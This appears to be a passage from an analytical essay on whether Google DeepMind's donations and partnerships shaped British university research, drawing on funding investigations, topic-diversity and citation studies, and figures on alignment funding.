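Most of the academics who took DeepMind's money stayed in their universities, so any effect of the money should show in their research there. Critics of technology companies think such money steers research towards the donor's interests. DeepMind holds that its gifts are neutral because recipients can work on whatever they like. A more favourable view of the company is that alignment was a fringe subject in universities and gained respectability, and access to large models, from its ties to a leading laboratory.

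### Oxford, Google and the Ethics and Society unit

In spring 2019, two publications linked to the New Statesman, a British political magazine, used freedom of information law to find out what technology companies were giving to British universities. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, Williams (2019) reported that Google had given Oxford at least £17 million in five years. That averages about £3.4 million a year, almost enough to pay for the Cambridge chair every year.

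Much of the Oxford money went to technical research, but no breakdown by subject has been found. The five years seem to go back to 2014, so the total may include the seven-figure contribution that came with Google's purchase of the two Oxford companies. The total shows that Google was a large donor, but determining whether any recipients changed subject would require knowing what they worked on before.

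The investigation's findings about the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies digital technology and society, are more revealing. In January 2017 three of its academics, Luciano Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued in a law journal that European data law doesn't give people a right to an explanation of decisions machines make about them. On their reading, a customer refused a loan by a bank's software couldn't use that law to demand the reasons. This interpretation suits companies that sell such software, and other experts worried about its consequences. The three then received a Google grant, which the institute said had paid for a workshop inside the company. Later in 2017 DeepMind agreed to fund a project on explainable and accountable algorithms, which Wachter led from January 2018.

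On this account the article came before both grants, so the grants can't have produced the argument, though they may have rewarded it. A company that funds academics whose published views it already likes doesn't have to change anyone's mind, and those academics end up with more time and staff than colleagues who disagree with them. But the institute pointed out that Wachter and Mittelstadt had since written papers that criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation.

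The acknowledgements are harder to defend. Williams found two papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability, published after the project began, that didn't mention DeepMind's money. The institute produced four papers that did acknowledge Google or DeepMind, but all four dated from April 2019 or later, about when the journalists started work. The institute refused to disclose the size of its Google grants. Oxford confirmed that it hadn't rejected any funding offer from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in five years.

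DeepMind's grant probably came through DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit the company launched in October 2017, since the subject and the date both fit. DeepMind (2017) planned for the unit to conduct and fund research with experts from the humanities and social sciences. According to SiliconANGLE, Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google in Europe, ran it with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. The unit had eight staff, and DeepMind hoped to triple that within a year. It also had six outside fellows, including FHI's Nick Bostrom, according to IBTimes UK.

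DeepMind's ethics unit promised that its grants would be unrestricted and that it wouldn't try to influence results, according to Science Trends. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) lists openness about funding among the unit's principles. If the unit funded the Oxford project, the two papers without an acknowledgement fell short of that principle, though academics write their own acknowledgements and the donor may not see them before publication.

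The unit's subjects included privacy, the economic effects of AI, and the management of AI risks. An alignment project could have fitted under risk management, particularly with Bostrom as an adviser. But DeepMind already had a technical safety team, which it described separately in its review of the year (DeepMind, 2017), and its Oxford grant funded work on legal questions about software already in use. The lawyers and philosophers who did this work would probably not have worked on alignment otherwise, so the grant is unlikely to have drawn anybody away from alignment. No total for the unit's spending on universities has been found.

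### What the tobacco comparison can show

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 the American tobacco companies promised to support independent research on smoking and health, and by 1986 their research council had awarded $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to projects unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who controlled the money rejected proposals that accepted nicotine was addictive. The industry preferred to pay for basic cancer science, or for research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. Even if every scientist involved was honest, the public would still get a distorted picture, because the industry chose which questions to fund.

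Abdalla and Abdalla recorded which computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had won a grant or award from a large technology company. They counted anyone with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015 as an ethics researcher.

| Professors | Had a company grant or award | Share of those with a clear record | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 52% of 149 | 29% of 267 |
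| AI | 48 | 58% of 83 | 36% of 135 |
| AI ethics | 19 | 58% of 33 | 39% of 49 |

The same tables give 58% for both ethics researchers and AI researchers in general, so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists, although people often quote the ethics figure as a sign that companies have bought their critics. That figure is also uncertain. Because 16 of the 49 ethics researchers had no clear record, the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. The share rises to 97% (32 of 33) when it also includes company money during a PhD and any past job at a company, including a student internship.

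None of the four universities Abdalla and Abdalla studied is British, and they say they can't prove intent. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over their internal papers, but nobody has a comparable archive for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that companies can influence research without intending to. A professor who depends on company grants has a reason to make her next proposal a little more agreeable to the company, and may do it without noticing.

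That mechanism hardly applies to Neil Lawrence, whose chair is already paid for. It could have more effect on a postdoctoral fellow with two years of salary left, who may want a job at Google DeepMind or a reference from one of its scientists.

Google has itself accepted that funding from others can bias research. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a pressure group, identified 329 papers on policy questions of interest to Google that the company had in some way funded. Google questioned the group's work because the group had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

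### Has AI research narrowed?

If company influence were widespread, academics might be crowding into the subjects companies like. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos tried to measure this in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review). A program then grouped words that tend to appear together in the papers' summaries into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too general or made no sense.

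They measured diversity in three ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of how evenly the papers are spread and how different the topics are:

diversity = sum, over every pair of topics, of (share of topic 1) × (share of topic 2) × (distance between them)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, each with half the papers. If the distance between them is 0.9, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.23. If the distance is only 0.2, the index falls to 0.05. If the distance is 0.9 but 90% of the papers are on one topic, the index is about 0.08.

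The diversity of AI research topics rose after 2012, as deep learning spread, then levelled off in about 2017 and fell on some measures. Papers with at least one company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendations, advertising and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics. Company papers also had about twice as many citations on average (26.5 against 13.6), and 60% of them had a university co-author, so companies' choice of topics could influence other researchers.

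The result is less solid when the comparison is between organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations in 18 versions of the analysis, allowing for how much each organisation published. Companies were clearly narrower in five versions, and in the other 13 the difference could easily be chance. Stanford, MIT and Berkeley were among the narrowest institutions, along with Google and Microsoft. That might reflect company influence, since these universities collaborate a lot with companies, or ambitious researchers everywhere might be chasing the same promising methods. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and leave causes to future work.

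The evidence on alignment is mixed. Companies were over-represented in research on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), which is a safety subject. They were under-represented in statistical machine learning, which includes the Bayesian methods Deisenroth and Lawrence built their careers on. Two of DeepMind's British chairs therefore went to people whose specialities companies tended to neglect, which seems at odds with the idea that the funding narrowed the field.

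More recent studies haven't settled the matter. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end. Their evidence that company-funded research is narrower is slight. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, against 75% for papers with public or charitable money and 72% for papers with no funder. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of those with other funders, but this measure divides an index by the number of papers in a way that automatically favours smaller groups. The median citation counts are more reliable, and they are also higher for company-funded papers (86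 against 44).

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), which covers AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025, reports that universities and companies now write papers together less often than one would expect. It leaves open whether they are also working on increasingly different subjects. If they are, academics may be less exposed to companies' priorities than they were in 2019, but also less able to get their help.

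The best evidence that company money changes what academics study comes from social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that 49% of papers had industry ties. These ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves affect people. That pattern would suit a social media company, but it could also have arisen because companies looked for academics who were already studying users. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI departments in Britain, where the equivalent pattern would be a shortage of DeepMind-funded work on faults in Google's models.

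### How free were the recipients?

DeepMind describes its chairs at Cambridge, UCL and the University of Alberta in Canada as "unrestricted funding" for researchers to follow their own academic interests. When Williams asked, it also called its gifts to Oxford "unrestricted donations". As far as the public record shows, this is true. The British professors and most of the fellows continued their existing work, and nothing suggests that the company told any of them to stop.

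A donation can change the balance of a university's research even if every professor is free to choose their own work. If a department has ten professors, one of whom works on machine learning, and a donor pays for an eleventh in the same subject, the share working on machine learning rises from 10% to 18%, although all eleven work on what they want. The new professor then takes on doctoral students and sits on hiring panels, and the subject grows again. A professorship in AI safety funded on the same terms would have left its holder just as free, but shifted the department towards that subject instead.

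Similarly, Google's grant to Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI in late 2023 was unrestricted but came with subjects attached: responsible AI, health care and sustainability. The grant, whose size Varsity doesn't report, also supported a postdoctoral fellowship. Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the collaboration, was both a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a Cambridge professor. When one person knows what both sides want, the two sides can agree on a programme without writing conditions into the gift. Google probably also had some influence as the centre's first funding partner, since a new centre has few other supporters to please.

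Anna Korhonen, the centre's director, credited Google with enabling its interdisciplinary research, though a Cambridge centre might well have chosen the same three subjects without Google. "Responsible AI" can include some safety work, but there is no sign that the grant funded alignment research.

### How much British AI research depends on DeepMind

DeepMind's influence on British AI comes much more from its own research than from its gifts. Paul Nightingale of the University of Sussex and James Phillips of UCL, a former science adviser in Downing Street, looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2020, 2021 and 2022. According to Verdict, the British share was 7.84%, or 1.86% without DeepMind, so the company accounted for about three-quarters of it.

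Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed‘ by US and China in priority areas* (2023) reports the same analysis with comparisons to other countries. Without DeepMind, Britain was well behind France (4.9%) and Germany (4.2%) and about level with Switzerland (1.7%), which has far fewer people. Only one British university was among the top 100 institutions producing such papers, compared with four in Canada.

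The analysis hadn't been peer reviewed. Verdict says it measured shares of citations, while Times Higher Education says it measured shares of authors. If the sample was 300 papers, 1.86% is equivalent to only five or six, and a couple more from Edinburgh would have changed the ranking. Leaving out DeepMind's papers also leaves out any university co-authors on them. If DeepMind had never existed, some of its staff would presumably have written papers at British universities, so the share would probably have been higher than 1.86%.

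Zeta Alpha, a research search service, found a similar proportion for 2022 alone, when 11 of the 16 papers with a British contribution in that year's top 100 were DeepMind's. Science Business' *Google's DeepMind leads European scoreboard in AI citations* (2024) found that articles led by DeepMind between 2020 and 2024 had 15,213 citations, more than those of the next seven European institutions combined.

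Universities look better on broader measures. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* cites figures from the publisher Elsevier showing that British AI papers rose from 2,660 in 2015 to 14,279 in 2024, although world output grew faster. The top 100 includes only the most prominent papers, and many of those in AI need more computing power than a university can afford.

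The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, treats DeepMind as a symbol of Britain's inability to compete at the frontier without American backing. That may be right, but most of this backing is Google paying for its own laboratory. If a British university lost every DeepMind scholarship, the 1.86% would hardly change. DeepMind's influence on academics is indirect. A doctoral student who wants to do the most visible AI research in the country will read what DeepMind publishes and hope to work there, whether or not it pays her fees.

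In a June 2023 report, Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, used the analysis to argue that Britain relied too heavily on one American-owned company. They wanted a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. They also complained that the government's new AI taskforce had a starting budget of £100 million, less than a tenth of what Google DeepMind spent in a year. The taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, has since become a partner of the company and a rival funder of alignment research.

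### Did company ties help alignment?

There seem to be no figures for how many alignment papers British universities have produced over time, or for the share with a Google DeepMind co-author. The closest source is a table in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and so on) from January 2020 to March 2025.

| | Academic | Company |
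|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety and reliability share | 14% | 20% |

The counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with three university authors and one company author adds 0.75 to the university count and 0.25 to the company count. Universities published more on safety, but safety made up a larger share of what companies published. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and did little on policy or on what goes wrong after release.

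On these figures, working with a company would be more likely to lead an academic towards alignment than away from it. The 20% probably exaggerates the companies' interest, though, because they can publish safety papers without revealing much, while a good deal of their product research stays secret and uncounted. The category is also wider than alignment, and the table has no separate figures for Britain. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that industry's dominance has already affected what people study in AI safety, and that research without an obvious product will always struggle for resources inside a company.

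Standing is hard to measure, but citations are a rough guide. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author had about twice as many citations as others, even after they controlled for topic, year and number of institutions. An alignment paper by an Oxford philosopher and a DeepMind engineer probably reached more machine learning researchers than the philosopher could have alone. Part of the citation gap will exist because companies choose to work with people whose papers are already popular.

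There is less evidence for the claim about data and models. The two best-known safety experiments from British universities with a DeepMind connection, the UCL debate study and Oxford's work on semantic entropy, used models from other companies. The joint research on interruptions and incentives was mainly mathematics and needed no large model. Some less prominent projects may have depended on DeepMind's systems.

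The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) gives the UK government's AI Security Institute priority access to the company's frontier models and joint research on safety. British scientists get priority access to other products, such as AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for forecasting. This suggests that a Cambridge biologist could benefit directly, while an alignment researcher there would need to go through the institute. The agreement lasts three years, isn't legally binding and doesn't commit either side to spending anything.

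The need for access can also leave researchers relying on a company's goodwill. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research on these systems is nearly impossible unless companies open them up. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) uses the term "performative collaboration" for projects that a company sets up mainly for its own purposes. Its example is a Meta project in which company researchers worked with two lead academics who already had ties to Meta. The leads could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Similar rules would put an alignment researcher in a weak position if they wanted to show that Gemini deceives its users.

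### Who else paid for alignment

Since 2025 the largest dedicated funding source with a published total has been the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The backers include UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the public research councils, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have also contributed. Google DeepMind isn't among the named funders.

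| Source | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's donations and sponsorships, 2017–2024 | £67 million worldwide | No breakdown by subject |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | £27 million worldwide | Alignment |
| AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants | At most £4 million | Protecting services such as health care and transport from AI risks |
| New AI laboratories led by Oxford and UCL, from 2026 | Up to £60 million over six years | Basic AI research |
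| UKRI's AI strategy | £1.6 billion over four years | AI of all kinds |

OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project, a British-run alignment fund, is £5.6 million, according to the UK government. DeepMind donated £3.9 million to academia in 2024, across all subjects and countries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is a single contribution to a fund that may last several years. But OpenAI has put more into this fund than DeepMind has visibly given to alignment through its British gifts.

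UKRI's strategy averages £400 million a year in public money for AI in general, and DeepMind's average of £8.4 million is about 2% of that. The strategy includes the two new laboratories, which the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* announced in June 2026. They will look for cheaper and more reliable ways to build AI. This isn't alignment research, though some of it may be useful for alignment. Each laboratory has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students.

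The table leaves out charities and ARIA's own programmes, so it understates the total funding for alignment in Britain. Charities and private donors seem to have paid for some of FHI's side of the joint research with DeepMind. DeepMind's money would also have looked larger beside the funding available in 2018, when someone starting a PhD couldn't have applied to the Alignment Project.

The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports over 300 applications for its 20 systemic safety grants, which were worth up to £200,000 each. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round and funded 60, about one in 13. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the AI Security Institute also offers more computing power than a university can normally provide. Some applicants will have relabelled research they were already doing. Even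 so, many more academics were evidently willing to work on alignment than there was money to fund.

Some of the winners came from well outside the subject. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and they have a grant to apply their methods to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether an existing technique for training models can also steer them towards safer results. This is what one would expect if money for a named subject draws people into it, though they may have been moving that way already. DeepMind has earmarked money in Britain for antimicrobial resistance and genomics.
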